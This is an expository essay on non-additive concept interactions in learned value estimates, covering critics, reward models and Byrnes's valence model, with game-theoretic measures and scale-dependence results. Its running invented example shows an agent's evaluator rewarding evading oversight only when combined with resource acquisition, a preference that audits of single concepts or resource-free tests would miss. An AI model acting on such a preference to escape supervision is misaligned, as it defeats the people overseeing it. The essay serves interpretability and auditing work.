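# Non-additive interactions between concepts in learned value estimates

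## Value estimates for sets of concepts

A learned value estimate is the number that a trained evaluator assigns to a thought, a plan or a state of affairs, and it helps determine what an agent does next. Often one part of a plan explains most of its score. A plan to cook dinner, for example, scores well because someone gets to eat, and the choice of pan hardly matters. But sometimes a plan scores high and no single concept in it explains why. An evaluator may assign a low value to acquiring resources and a negative value to evading human oversight, yet assign a very high value to a plan that does both. The concepts in such a plan interact non-additively, which means that their combined value is higher (or, in other cases, lower) than the sum of their separate values.

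Cooperative game theory addressed this problem before machine learning existed. It studies what groups of players can earn by acting together, starting from the earnings of every possible group. Its definitions still apply if we treat concepts as the players.

### Learned evaluators

In reinforcement learning a program, the agent, learns by trial and error from rewards, which are numbers that arrive as it acts. Murphy's *Reinforcement Learning* (2024) defines the value of a state as the expected reward-to-go, that is, the rewards still to come, each shrunk by a discount factor γ for every step of delay:

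G_t = r_t + γ r_{t+1} + γ² r_{t+2} + …

V(s) = the expected value of G_t, given that the agent is in state s at time t

With γ = 0.99, a reward of 1 that is fifteen steps away adds about 0.86 to the value of the present state. In all but small environments, nobody can calculate this expectation exactly, so many agents have a critic, usually a neural network, that learns from experience to predict it. The critic's prediction is called a value estimate. Rewards arrive after the event, but a value estimate is a forecast, so it can be high before anything good has happened, and it can be wrong. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Bista, 2026) lists confusing value estimates with rewards as the first of several practical pitfalls.

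A reward model does a similar job for language models, with human judgement in the place of the environment. Developers collect pairs of answers to the same prompt, ask people which answer is better, and train a network to output one score per answer. The network is typically a language model with a small linear layer on top. Lambert's *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) sets out the usual training rule, the Bradley–Terry model, which turns two scores into a probability:

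P(a judge prefers i to j) = σ(r_i − r_j), where σ(z) = 1 / (1 + e^(−z))

A reward model's predicted preferences depend only on the differences between scores. Adding the same constant to every score doesn't change the predictions, so the model's zero point is arbitrary.

The brain may contain an evaluator of this sort too. Steven Byrnes, a researcher on the safety of brain-like AI, sketches one in *Valence series 1. Introduction* (2023). In his model one part of the brain proposes a thought ("I could open the window right now") and another part assigns that thought a valence, a single number. If the valence is positive, the thought stays and may lead to action. If it is negative, the brain throws the thought out and picks another, partly at random. Byrnes compares this to a bacterium that keeps swimming while its course is good and tumbles in a new direction when it is not. He describes valence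 as a mixture of critic and reward: like a critic it looks ahead, so that walking to the shop can appeal to someone who wants the candy there, but innate circuits can also set it directly, as when something hurts. All this is his own hypothesis, and he grants that even its starting point, that the brain does reinforcement learning with a model of the world, is somewhat controversial. (He also holds that the learned part of valence is roughly linear in the pieces of a thought.)

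A critic, a reward model and Byrnes's scorer each evaluate a whole input and output a single number, which doesn't show how much each part of the input contributed. Finding that out requires dividing the input into parts and checking what the evaluator outputs when some of them are missing.

### Concepts, vocabularies and baselines

Here, a concept is a unit of the agent's world-model (its learned picture of what exists and how it behaves) that can be present in or absent from a plan. In *Valence & Normativity* (2023), the second post in his series, Byrnes explains his liking for the moon as a learned heuristic that raises the valence of the current thought when the moon concept is active in his world-model. Looking at the moon tonight and visiting it someday are different thoughts, but the heuristic raises the valence of both because both contain the moon concept.

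The vocabulary is the list of concepts into which the analyst divides the plan, and it varies between analysts. *Interpretable Reward Modeling with Active Concept Bottlenecks* (2025) builds a reward model on attributes of a response such as helpfulness and correctness. In *reward-lens*, a software library for inspecting reward models, Nadaf (2026) starts from a list that includes confidence, formality, agreement, verbosity, hedging and helpfulness, and recommends that users supply their own.

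The analyst's choice of concepts affects the value estimates. Byrnes points out that "going to the gym" has no valence of its own, because the same trip can appear in an appealing thought about keeping a New Year's resolution or in an unappealing one about visiting a loud, cold, smelly room. An analyst whose vocabulary has only the entry "go to the gym" will find that its score changes from one day to the next, with no other concept to explain the change. The evaluator may also divide plans into different concepts than the analyst does.

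Value estimates can also depend on the baseline, which is whatever stands in for a concept when it counts as absent. If "evades oversight" is removed from a written plan, the new text might leave oversight unmentioned, in which case the evaluator has to fill in whatever is usual, or it might state that the agent works under full supervision. A trained evaluator may well score these two plans differently. The same choice comes up inside a network. Nadaf's library can knock out a component of a reward model by replacing its activity with zeros or with the same component's activity on a rival answer.

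Given a vocabulary and a baseline, the evaluator can in principle score every subset of the concepts in a plan. The value table lists these scores. For each subset S, v(S) is the value estimate of the plan in which the concepts in S are present and the baseline replaces the rest. The empty subset, ∅, is the empty plan. A plan with n concepts has 2^n subsets, so the table has 8 entries for three concepts and 1,048,576 for twenty.

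### Additive, superadditive and subadditive tables

A value table is additive if every subset is worth the baseline value plus a fixed amount for each concept in it:

v(S) = v(∅) + the sum of a_i over all concepts i in S

Applying the formula to a single concept gives a_i = v({i}) − v(∅), which determines each a_i. The scores of the empty plan and of each concept alone therefore determine the whole table. With twenty concepts, that means twenty-one scores determine about a million. Banknotes are additive in the same way, since two tens are worth twenty whatever else is in the wallet.

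The other two definitions presuppose v(∅) = 0. A table is superadditive if two separate groups of concepts are never worth less together than the sum of their separate values. In symbols, for any S and T with no concept in common,

v(S ∪ T) ≥ v(S) + v(T).

A value table v is superadditive if v(S ∪ T) ≥ v(S) + v(T) for all disjoint sets S and T. For example, a left shoe and a right shoe are worth little separately but much more as a pair. The table is subadditive if the inequality is reversed, as with two umbrellas, which are worth hardly more than one to a single person in the rain. An additive table with v(∅) = 0 satisfies both inequalities with equality. Many tables satisfy neither. A table that includes both the shoes and the umbrellas is not superadditive because of the umbrellas, and not subadditive because of the shoes.

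The inequalities are meaningless without the condition v(∅) = 0. Suppose that two concepts are worth 1 and −1 alone and 6 together, so the pair is worth more than the sum of its members, which is 0. Adding 10 to every score changes none of a reward model's preferences, but the concepts are now worth 11 and 9 alone and 16 together, which is less than their sum of 20. The inequality fails because the sum includes the added constant twice, while the pair's score includes it only once. Subtracting the score of the empty plan from every entry first prevents this. The subtraction doesn't affect comparisons between plans, because it preserves the differences between their scores.

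### A plan with three concepts

The following example has invented numbers; they come from no experiment. An agent has an assigned task and considers plans that may contain any of three concepts:

- A: finishing the assigned task
- R: acquiring resources
- E: evading oversight

The baseline is an agent that leaves the task undone, acquires nothing and stays under supervision. The table below shows the estimated value of each set of concepts beside the sum of the concepts' separate values.

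| Concepts in the plan | Value estimate v | Sum of the separate values | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| none | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| A | 2 | 2 | 0 |
| R | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| E | −1 | −1 | 0 |
| A, R | 3 | 3 | 0 |
| A, E | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| R, E | 6 | 0 | 6 |
| A, R, E | 8 | 2 | 6 |

A critic could learn values like these just by predicting returns, without a rule about oversight. In one possible training history, supervisors took back most of the resources that the agent acquired in plain view, so resources alone came to predict only a small return. Evading supervision without acquiring anything led to trouble and no gain. But the agent kept the resources it acquired out of sight, and they increased its returns for a long time afterwards.

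The table is not additive, as the last two rows show. It is superadditive, and with three concepts one can check this by hand, because there are only six ways to set two separate groups side by side:

- A with R: 3 against 2 + 1 = 3
- A with E: 1 against 2 − 1 = 1
- R with E: 6 against 1 − 1 = 0
- A with RE: 8 against 2 + 6 = 8
- R with AE: 8 against 1 + 1 = 2
- E with AR: 8 against −1 + 3 = 2

The joint value is never smaller than the sum of the separate values. The two are equal when the split is between A and something else. The joint value is larger only when R and E start on opposite sides of the split and end up in the same plan.

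Adding a concept can lower the score even when values are superadditive. Adding E to a plan that contains only A lowers the score from 2 to 1. This satisfies the inequality because E alone is worth −1.

### Reading motives from a value estimate

Scoring each concept alone would mislead an auditor about which plan this agent favours. With access to the evaluator, the auditor would find scores of 2 for the assigned task (A), 1 for resources (R) and −1 for evading oversight (E). These scores are correct, but they suggest that the agent cares most about its task, mildly likes resources and is averse to escaping supervision. If the auditor added them up, the predicted favourite would be the plan with A and R but not E, at 3 points. The evaluator does give that plan 3 points, but it gives 8 to the plan with all three concepts, for which the auditor's sum is 2. The auditor would therefore predict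 the wrong plan and treat E as harmless. Even the plan with R and E, which drops the assigned task, scores 6, more than doing the task with extra resources under supervision.

If the numbers are scores from a reward model, the Bradley–Terry rule converts the difference between two scores into the predicted probability that a judge will choose one plan over the other. Finishing the task scores one point higher than finishing it while evading oversight, so the model predicts that a judge will choose the honest plan 73% of the time. When resources are added to both plans, the evasive plan scores five points higher, and the model predicts that a judge will choose it more than 99% of the time.

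Watching the agent's behaviour may not correct the mistake. Byrnes suggests that the brain tries to replace the bad parts of a thought and keep the good ones, as far as the parts can be separated. An agent that used the invented table and revised its plans this way would remove E from the plan with A and E, because that raises the score from 1 to 2. It would keep E in the full plan, because removing it there would lower the score by five points. An auditor who tested the agent only where there were no resources to gain would therefore see it choose supervision every time.

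Researchers have measured how real evaluators score individual items. In *Reward Model Interpretability via Optimal and Pessimal Tokens*, Christian, Kirk and colleagues (2025) had ten open-source reward models score every token in their vocabularies (the words and word fragments each model can read) as an answer to "What, in one word, is the greatest thing ever?" The scores revealed large differences between models with similar training, and low scores for words that name certain groups of people. The study also showed how much a word's score depends on context. When the question was about the worst thing ever, words with negative sentiment received the higher scores. Christian and colleagues note that a term may be appropriate in an educational context and inappropriate in another, which a single score for the word alone cannot express.

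One method in Nadaf's library breaks a reward model's internal activity into a long list of features and gives each feature a number for how strongly it pushes the final score up or down. It can do this without running the model on any answer. Nadaf cautions that a component's calculated contribution to the score and the effect of intervening on that component are different quantities and can disagree.

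Single items are attractive mainly because it is feasible to score all of them. The Llama 3 models that Christian and colleagues studied have about 128,000 tokens, so there are about 128,000 one-token answers to score, but about 16 billion two-token answers. For answers longer than one token, Christian and colleagues did not score every possibility and instead used an optimisation method that searches for extreme scores. This method can find a striking combination but cannot establish that there are no others. Plans divided into a handful of concepts have far fewer combinations to score than free text, but the number still doubles with every concept the analyst adds to the vocabulary.

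## What it means for concepts to interact

The inequality that defines superadditivity applies to a whole value table. It holds in the invented example, but it doesn't show that resources and evading oversight are the pair responsible. Identifying the pair requires a measure for particular concepts. The simplest one compares how much a concept adds to a plan's value with and without another concept in the plan.

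### Pairwise interaction

Take a plan that already contains some set of concepts S, the context, and two further concepts i and j. Adding j to this plan changes its value by v(S ∪ {j}) − v(S). If the plan also contains i, adding j changes the value by v(S ∪ {i, j}) − v(S ∪ {i}). The pairwise interaction of i and j in the context S is the amount by which the presence of i raises what j adds:

I(i, j | S) = v(S ∪ {i, j}) − v(S ∪ {i}) − v(S ∪ {j}) + v(S)

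Swapping i and j leaves the formula unchanged, so if i makes j more valuable, j makes i more valuable by the same amount. *Faith-Shap* (Tsai, Yeh and Ravikumar, 2022), a paper on explaining the predictions of machine learning models, uses this quantity as the basic measure of how two input features act together.

In the invented example, resources (R) and evading oversight (E) have an interaction of 6 − 1 − (−1) + 0 = 6 in the empty plan. If the plan already contains the assigned task (A), the interaction is still 8 − 3 − 1 + 2 = 6. The task doesn't interact with anything. For example, A and R have an interaction of 3 − 2 − 1 + 0 = 0 in the empty plan and 8 − 1 − 6 + (−1) = 0 in a plan with E.

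This measure does not require v(∅) = 0. A constant added to every score appears in the formula twice with a plus sign and twice with a minus sign, so it cancels. The arbitrary zero point of a reward model therefore does not affect the result.

A table is additive exactly when every pairwise interaction in every context is zero. If the table is additive, the fixed amounts in the formula cancel, so every interaction is zero. Conversely, if every interaction is zero, no concept changes what any other concept adds, so each concept adds a fixed amount regardless of the plan, which is the definition of an additive table.

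### Dividends

A plan with twenty concepts has 190 pairs, and each pair has 262,144 possible contexts, which gives almost 50 million pairwise interactions. These are all computed from a table with about a million entries, so most of them repeat information. Dividends avoid this repetition because there is exactly one for each set of concepts.

The dividend m(S) is the part of v(S) that no smaller set inside S accounts for. One can compute dividends from the bottom up. The dividend of the empty set is v(∅), and the dividend of any other set is its value minus the dividends of all the smaller sets inside it. As a single formula,

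m(S) = Σ over T ⊆ S of (−1)^(|S|−|T|) v(T)

where |S| is the number of concepts in S. The value of S itself has a plus sign, the values of the sets with one concept fewer have a minus sign, those with two fewer have a plus sign, and so on. Game theorists know this number as the Harsanyi dividend, and mathematicians know it as the Möbius coefficient. In the example v(∅) = 0, and the other dividends are:

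| Set | Calculation | Dividend |
|---|---|---|
| A | 2 − 0 | 2 |
| R | 1 − 0 | 1 |
| E | −1 − 0 | −1 |
| A, R | 3 − 2 − 1 + 0 | 0 |
| A, E | 1 − 2 + 1 + 0 | 0 |
| R, E | 6 − 1 + 1 + 0 | 6 |
| A, R, E | 8 − (3 + 1 + 6) + (2 + 1 − 1) − 0 | 0 |

The full plan's 8 points are therefore 2 for the task, 1 for resources, −1 for evading oversight, and 6 for the interaction between resources and evasion.

The value of every set is the sum of the dividends of its subsets:

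v(S) = Σ over T ⊆ S of m(T)

To prove this, we replace each m(T) with its formula and count how often v(U) appears for a given subset U. It appears once for every T that contains U and lies inside S, with a plus sign if T has an even number of concepts that are not in U and a minus sign if the number is odd. If U is smaller than S, we can pick a concept x that is in S but not in U, and pair each T that lacks x with the same set plus x. The two sets in each pair give v(U) opposite signs, so these terms cancel. This leaves only v(S), which appears once with a plus sign.

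Heidari, Li and Rabusseau (2026), in *Tractable Shapley Values and Interactions via Tensor Networks*, put the same fact in the form of a polynomial. Let a, r and e each equal 1 if the concept is in the plan and 0 if it isn't. The whole table of eight values then fits in one line:

v = 2a + r − e + 6re

Each coefficient is a dividend, and the product re equals 1 only when both concepts are present.

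Dividends also explain how an interaction can change with the context. The interaction of i and j in the context S is the sum of m(T ∪ {i, j}) over all subsets T of S. This is the pair's own dividend in the empty plan, and a larger context adds the dividends of larger sets. The interaction of R and E stays at 6 when the plan includes the task, because the dividend of all three together is zero. The competing interaction indices, which score combinations of concepts, are different weightings of the dividends.

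### Complements, substitutes, reversals and thresholds

Two concepts are complements if their interaction is positive and substitutes if it is negative. A tent and a campsite booking are complements, while a bus and a taxi to the same flight are substitutes. The values below are again invented.

| Concepts | Neither | First alone | Second alone | Both | Interaction |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Complements: tent, campsite booking | 0 | 1 | 1 | 5 | 3 |
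| Substitutes: bus, taxi | 0 | 4 | 4 | 4 | −4 |
| Reversal of sign: resources, evading oversight | 0 | 1 | −1 | 6 | 6 |

Resources and evading oversight are complements, and resources reverse the effect of evading oversight. Evading oversight lowers the value by 1 without resources and raises it by 5 with them. By contrast, the tent improves the plan with or without a booking, and the booking changes only the amount.

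In medicine, the association between a treatment and a disease can reverse from one group of people to another. Berrington de González and Cox (2007), in *Interpretation of interaction*, cite a British cohort study of endometrial cancer and one type of hormone replacement therapy. Among women with a body mass index below 25, those who had ever used the therapy had 1.54 times the risk of those who had not. Among obese women, those who had ever used it had 0.67 times the risk of those who had not. Berrington de González and Cox describe such reversals as relatively rare but usually of considerable interest.

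Whether two concepts count as complements or substitutes depends on which side of each concept the analyst calls present. Suppose the vocabulary contains "stays under supervision" instead of "evades oversight", and the baseline is an agent that evades oversight. The interaction with resources is then −6, so the pair counts as substitutes. Resources still reverse the sign of the effect, since supervision raises the value by 1 without them and lowers it by 5 with them.

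A threshold produces a more complicated pattern, because the concepts have no effect until enough of them are present. Suppose a plan needs approval from a committee with members X, Y and Z, and each concept represents winning over one of them.

| Members won over | Value if two votes suffice | Value if all three are necessary |
|---|---|---|
| none | 0 | 0 |
| any one | 0 | 0 |
| any two | 1 | 0 |
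| all three | 1 | 1 |

If all three votes are necessary, the only nonzero dividend is that of X, Y and Z together, which is 1. An analyst who scored only single concepts and pairs would get zero for each.

If two votes are enough, each pair has a dividend of 1 and the triple has a dividend of −2, because the third vote adds no value. X and Y are then complements in the empty plan, with an interaction of 1, but they become substitutes once the plan includes Z, with an interaction of 1 − 1 − 1 + 0 = −1.

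The two-vote table is still superadditive, because two separate groups can never both win the vote. A superadditive table can therefore contain negative interactions. Conversely, if v(∅) = 0 and no pairwise interaction is negative in any context, a group of concepts always adds at least as much to a plan as it is worth alone, so the table is superadditive.

### Concepts that merely occur together

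The interaction between two concepts depends on how the evaluator values plans, not on how often both concepts appear in the same plan. Even if the agent in the example considered resources only in plans that also contain its task, the interaction between A and R would still be zero.

The difference is hard to see for an analyst who has only the scores of plans that actually came up. If A and R always appear together, the analyst sees a value of 0 for plans with neither and 3 for plans with both. These scores fit two concepts worth 2 and 1 that simply add. They fit equally well with two concepts that are worthless alone and have a joint dividend of 3. To tell these apart, someone has to write plans that contain only one of the concepts and have the evaluator score them. (An evaluator's scores for plans unlike any in its training may be unreliable, so this test has its own weakness.)

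When concepts co-occur, the choice of baseline can also create a false interaction. Heidari and colleagues describe two standard ways to remove a feature from an input, both of which replace it with an average over a dataset. The observational method averages only over cases that match the input's remaining features, while the interventional method averages over all cases.

Suppose that an evaluator gives 2 points for A and 1 point for R, with no interaction, and that half the plans in the dataset contain both concepts and half contain neither. For a plan with both, the two methods give these values:

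| Concepts kept | Observational | Interventional |
|---|---|---|
| none | 1.5 | 1.5 |
| A | 3 | 2.5 |
| R | 3 | 2 |
| A, R | 3 | 3 |
| Interaction | −1.5 | 0 |

In the observational column, keeping A alone gives the full 3 points, because every plan in the dataset with A also has R. The two concepts therefore look like substitutes, even though the evaluator only adds them. The interventional method avoids this error, but it requires scoring combinations that never occur in the data.

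### Concepts that lead to other concepts

A concept can also get its value from something it causes. In Byrnes's example, walking to the shop is appealing because it leads to candy. Suppose the candy is worth 5, the walk itself is worth −1, and the evaluator's estimates assume that anyone who walks to the shop comes back with candy. If the baseline doesn't specify whether there will be candy, the walk alone scores 4, the candy alone scores 5, and both together score 4. The interaction is 4 − 4 − 5 + 0 = −5, because adding the two separate scores counts the candy twice. If the baseline instead states that there will be no candy, perhaps because the shop has sold out, the walk alone scores −1 and the interaction is 4 + 1 − 5 + 0 = 0.

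Evading oversight has a different causal role in the agent's invented history. It let the agent keep resources gained by other means, which changed what those resources led to. This kind of interaction remains when the baseline explicitly fixes every concept.

There is a further possibility, in which two concepts both contribute to some intermediate quantity that the analyst hasn't measured. Garcia-Marques, Garcia-Marques and Brauer (2014), in *Buy three but get only two*, illustrate it with a hypothetical five-kilometre race. Some runners receive a free registration one week before the race and others three months before, and some run alone and others with a friend. Both early registration and a friend lead to more training:

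| Condition | Training runs per week | Race time in minutes |
|---|---|---|
| Late registration, alone | 2 | 30 |
| Late registration, with a friend | 3 | 25 |
| Early registration, alone | 4 | 23 |
| Early registration, with a friend | 5 | 22 |

The effects on training are additive, since 5 − 4 − 3 + 2 = 0, but the effects on race time are not. Having a friend saves five minutes after late registration but only one minute after early registration, because extra training has diminishing returns. An evaluator that scored plans by race time would therefore have a real interaction between the two concepts, even though having a friend does not change how early registration affects training.

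### Dependence on scale

Race times and training runs rank the four conditions in the same order, but only one of them shows an interaction. The same can happen with any value table. If the empty plan is worth 1, adding one concept raises the value to 2, adding a different one raises it to 3, and adding both raises it to 6, then the interaction is 6 − 2 − 3 + 1 = 2. The natural logarithms of these values are 0, 0.69, 1.10 and 1.79, and their interaction is 1.79 − 1.10 − 0.69 + 0 = 0, because the first concept doubles the value and the second triples it, with or without the other.

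*On interpretation of interactions* (Loftus, 1978) is the classic source on this problem. Loftus imagines an experiment that tests recall after 5 and after 20 seconds, in two conditions. The probability of a correct answer falls further in one condition than in the other. A researcher who concludes that people forget faster in that condition is making a claim about stored information, which they can't observe. Loftus draws four possible increasing curves that link the quality of the information to the probability of a correct answer. Two of the curves imply the same interaction in the information, one implies no interaction, and one implies an interaction in the opposite direction.

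Berrington de González and Cox call an interaction removable if some transformation of the outcome scale makes the effects additive. In one of their examples, a lung cancer study, smokers had 21.7 times the risk of people who neither smoked nor were exposed to asbestos, people exposed to asbestos had 10.2 times the risk, and people with both exposures had 43.1 times the risk. Additive effects would have produced 30.9 and multiplicative effects 221.3. The interaction is thus positive on the risk scale, though not statistically significant, and clearly negative on the log scale. *Interaction Testing in Variation Analysis* (2024) accordingly defines the absence of interaction separately for each scale.

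Wagenmakers, Krypotos and colleagues (2011) write in *On the interpretation of removable interactions* that psychologists mostly overlooked the problem for decades. They showed 100 students and faculty members a graph with a removable interaction, and only four recognised it as one. They also found 66 significant interactions between pairs of two-level factors in the 2008 volume of *Psychology and Aging*. Only four of these were clearly of a kind that no increasing transformation can remove.

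### Why a reversal of sign survives rescaling

The interaction between resources and evading oversight belongs to the kind that no increasing transformation can remove. Let f be any strictly increasing function, so that a larger value always becomes a larger number. After rescaling, the interaction is

f(6) − f(1) − f(−1) + f(0) = [f(6) − f(1)] + [f(0) − f(−1)]

Both brackets are positive, because 6 is greater than 1 and 0 is greater than −1. The interaction is therefore positive on every such scale, although its size can change. The argument relies only on E lowering the value without R and raising it with R. The same is true in plans that contain the task, where adding E takes the value from 2 to 1 without resources and from 3 to 8 with them.

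The function has to be strictly increasing. Rohrer and Arslan point out in *Precise Answers to Vague Questions* that assigning the same number to everything would remove every interaction, along with every other difference.

Other features of the example depend on the scale. A and R have no interaction on the original scale, but if each value x becomes 2^x, their interaction is 8 − 4 − 2 + 1 = 3. The sign of the average effect of evading oversight (E) also depends on the scale. E changes the value by −1 without resources and by 5 with them, an average of 2. A scale that stretched the difference between −1 and 0 and compressed the difference between 1 and 6 could make this average negative.

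Garcia-Marques and colleagues prove a general version of the point for two factors with two levels each. They compare three effects: the average effect of each factor, and the interaction, measured as half the difference that one factor makes to the effect of the other. The smallest of the three is always open to doubt when the scale is unknown. For R and E, the three effects are 4, 2 and 3, so the average effect of E is in doubt but the interaction is not. For the values 1, 2, 3 and 6, they are 2, 3 and 1, so the interaction is in doubt.

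In a borderline case, a concept has exactly no effect in one context and some effect in another. In theory, no strictly increasing transformation can remove this interaction, because equal values stay equal. Wagenmakers and colleagues advise caution here, since experiments can rarely establish that an effect is exactly zero. A test that is too hard or too easy can also hide small differences.

Reversals aren't the only permanent interactions when concepts come in degrees. Loftus gives an example, taken from earlier work in measurement theory, with two factors that each have three levels:

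| | a | b | c |
|---|---|---|---|
| r | 0.50 | 0.70 | 0.90 |
| q | 0.45 | 0.50 | 0.65 |
| p | 0.10 | 0.35 | 0.55 |

Every row increases from left to right and every column increases from bottom to top, so there are no reversals. Suppose some rescaling made the table additive, so that each cell was the sum of a row number and a column number. Cell rb is larger than cell qc, so r + b > q + c. Cell qa is larger than cell pb, so q + a > p + b. Adding these inequalities and cancelling q and b gives r + a > p + c. But cell ra is 0.50 and cell pc is 0.55, so no such rescaling exists. The test requires only the order of the cells, and it would also apply to plans with different amounts of resources and degrees of evasion.

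### Evaluators with and without a fixed scale

Wagenmakers and colleagues doubt that there is a single proper scale that researchers could choose in reply to Loftus, since recall, stored information and the firing of neurons may be nonlinearly related to one another. Value estimates are easier to deal with if the question is how they affect choices, because the purpose for which the agent or its developers use the number determines which rescalings matter.

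An expected return has a nearly fixed scale, because the agent averages over uncertain outcomes. Suppose the agent can choose between a certain return of 3 and an even chance of 0 or 8. It takes the gamble, which has an expected return of 4. If each return were replaced by its square root, the certain option would have a value of 1.73 and the gamble 1.41, so the agent would choose the certain option. Only positive affine changes, which multiply every return by the same positive number and add the same constant, preserve all such choices. If v becomes cv + d, with c greater than zero, d cancels and the interaction is multiplied by c, so its sign stays the same.

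Removable interactions matter as much as reversals for an evaluator of this kind. The tent and the campsite booking never reverse each other's effects, but their interaction of 3 affects which risks are worth taking. Berrington de González and Cox warn that anyone who accepts only reversals as evidence of interaction will miss important cases.

The output of a reward model trained with the Bradley–Terry rule has two natural scales, log-odds and probability. The difference between two answers' scores is the logarithm of the odds that a judge prefers one to the other. Suppose that a plan and its rival have equal scores, and that each of two concepts adds 1 to the plan's score, with no interaction. The predicted probability that a judge prefers the plan rises from 0.50 to 0.73 with either concept alone and to 0.88 with both, so the interaction on the probability scale is 0.88 − 0.73 − 0.73 +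 0.50 = −0.08. If the rival starts 3 points ahead, the probability rises from 0.05 to 0.12 with either concept alone and to 0.27 with both, so the interaction is +0.08. On the probability scale, the concepts look like substitutes against an equal rival and like complements against a much stronger one, although their effects on the score are additive in both cases.

Rohrer and Arslan argue that the right scale depends on the decision. In their simulated company, a mentoring programme lowers the probability of quitting from 4.5% to 1.1% among remote workers and from 46.0% to 32.1% among on-site workers. The programme lowers the log-odds of quitting more among remote workers, but it prevents more resignations on site, which is what matters to a company that wants to keep as many people as possible.

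The same reasoning applies to reward models. A developer who trains a language model to maximize its average score uses the score as a return, so interactions in the score matter. Someone who wants to forecast people's choices needs the probabilities. Logarithms of the scores would help neither, because the scores' zero point is arbitrary. The logarithms of 1, 2, 3 and 6 are additive, but adding 1 to each value gives 2, 3, 4 and 7, whose logarithms are not.

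In Byrnes's model, valence has a meaningful zero because its sign determines whether the brain keeps a thought. A rescaling that moved the zero would change which thoughts the brain keeps. But this rule alone doesn't determine how far apart two positive valences are, so a rescaling that leaves the zero in place could still change most interactions.

If an evaluator is used only to rank plans, its scores have no fixed scale. For instance, a developer might generate several answers and keep the highest-scoring one. Any strictly increasing transformation of the scores would leave that choice unchanged. An agent that used the values 1, 2, 3 and 6 only for ranking would behave exactly like one with an additive evaluator.

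A reversal can still show up in rankings. Pahikkala, Numminen and colleagues (2025), in *Interaction Concordance Index*, study models that predict how strongly drugs bind to their targets in the body. A model that only adds a number for the drug to a number for the target must rank the drugs in the same order for every target. If the order changes between targets, no increasing rescaling of the predictions can make the model additive. In the invented example, four plans are enough for this test. The evaluator ranks the plan with E below the empty plan, but it ranks the plan with R and E above the plan with R alone.

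## Whether a learned value estimate is a sum over concepts

If learned evaluators were additive, every interaction would be zero and an auditor could safely score concepts one at a time. Steven Byrnes holds that the brain's learned evaluator is close to additive. His *Valence & Normativity* proposes that a thought consists of many small interlocking pieces and that its valence is roughly a linear function of the pieces' valences. For example, the valence of someone's thought of a teddy bear on their bed is some kind of weighted average of their valences for this particular teddy bear, teddy bears in general, things on their bed, fuzzy things and so on. The weights depend on how the person is thinking about it, including which aspects they pay attention to.

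Byrnes uses this model to explain why some kinds of thinking come more easily than others. In *Valence & Beliefs*, the third post in his series, he imagines trying to work out how to open a coconut. The piece "and then the coconut will be open" stays active while the brain searches for a way to open it. Because the model is linear, this piece adds positive valence to every thought along the way, so the search continues. Someone looking for flaws in their own design has to keep "and then the widget will fail" in mind, which adds negative valence to every thought and makes it tempting to stop.

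A weighted average of concept values can differ from their sum. Suppose the teddy bear is worth 4 and the bed is worth 2, and each gets full attention when alone and half when they appear together. The joint thought is then worth 3. If an empty thought is worth 0, the interaction is 3 − 4 − 2 + 0 = −3. Valence is linear in the amounts of attention, but the value table is not additive because each added concept takes attention away from the others. Byrnes's model therefore implies an additive table only if adding a concept leaves the weights of the other concepts unchanged.

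### Liking the thought of fighting what one dislikes

Byrnes himself raises a counterexample to the linear model. A pro-Israel reader who dislikes Hamas will probably like the thought of fighting Hamas, and the stronger the dislike, the more appealing the thought. But this thought necessarily activates the concept of Hamas, which in a linear model should make the thought less appealing. Such cases are easy to construct, because people who dislike something also tend to like the thought that it is about to end.

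Suppose, with invented numbers, that an empty thought is worth 0, the thought of an enemy −3, the thought of fighting −1, and the thought of fighting the enemy 4. A sum fails badly here, because the interaction is 4 − (−3) − (−1) + 0 = 8. Adding the enemy lowers the value of an empty thought by 3 but raises the value of a thought about fighting by 5. Because the effect changes sign, no increasing transformation of the scale can remove the interaction.

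"My team beats the rivals" and "the rivals beat my team" contain the same three concepts, so any rule that depends only on which concepts are present, even a complete value table, must give both thoughts the same value. To distinguish them, the vocabulary needs entries that include roles, such as "my team as the winner".

Byrnes adds an entry of this kind in his first reply to his counterexample. He suggests that "Hamas as the subject of my righteous indignation" is a separate concept with positive valence, even though the concept of Hamas alone has negative valence for the same person.

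### Learned guesses and innate overrides

Byrnes rewrote part of his answer in June 2026. He still believes the claim of linearity is basically right, though he isn't sure of all the details. In this version, the claim applies to the valence guess, the brain's learned estimate of upcoming valence, but not always to the actual valence that determines whether a thought stays.

Another of his posts, *The "long-term predictor", and TD learning*, explains how the guess and the actual valence can differ. A learned predictor produces the guess, and innate circuitry switches between two modes. In "defer-to-predictor mode", the guess becomes the actual valence. In "override mode", the innate circuitry replaces the guess with its own assessment. Byrnes's example is a cold person going upstairs to put on a sweater. During the thirty seconds on the stairs, nothing good has happened yet, so the innate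 circuitry defers to the guess, which is positive and keeps the person walking. Once the sweater is on, its warmth and softness trigger an override. The predictor learns from overrides like this one, which is why the idea of the sweater was already appealing.

Actual valence is therefore also linear whenever the brain defers to the guess. During an override, actual valence depends on how the particular innate drive works, and Byrnes thinks this explains why people take pleasure in an enemy's defeat.

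Byrnes explains thoughts about avoiding something bad differently. Someone who plans to avoid traffic may mostly be imagining clear roads, which are simply good. In other cases, the person may alternate between imagining the bad thing, which causes anxiety, and realising that it won't happen, which brings relief. He suspects that innate drives are involved in the relief.

The appeal to overrides has a testable consequence. Suppose that innate drives supplied all four of the invented values (0 for neither concept, −3 for the enemy alone, −1 for fighting alone and 4 for both) and that the four thoughts came up equally often. The linear guess with the smallest squared error would give −2, −1, 1 and 2, which is wrong by 2 in every case. More experience would not reduce the error unless the brain also formed a separate concept of fighting the enemy.

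A commenter on the post doubted the claim of linearity. The commenter thought Byrnes seemed to be constructing a new family of concepts after the fact to fit the linear model, and had given little reason to expect that such a family always exists. The commenter also asked how a person comes to have a privileged set of concepts that explains their valences.

Byrnes replied that he had deliberately not justified the claim. He would rather wait until someone else publishes a correct model of concepts in the cortex, and he does not want to speed that up. He added that little in the series depends on linearity except the account of brainstorming. That account would probably need only a weaker claim, perhaps that valence "can be approximately linear under certain circumstances".

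The weaker claim seems to be enough for the coconut example, which only requires that an attractive goal usually makes thoughts about reaching it more attractive. It would not justify predicting a plan's value from the values of its concepts, because the plans an auditor cares about most may be the exceptions. The distinction between guess and actual valence makes the stronger claim more precise, but it also adds a way to explain away counterexamples. Anyone who attributes a failure of linearity to an override needs evidence of the override other than the failure itself.

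### Every value table is linear in conjunction concepts

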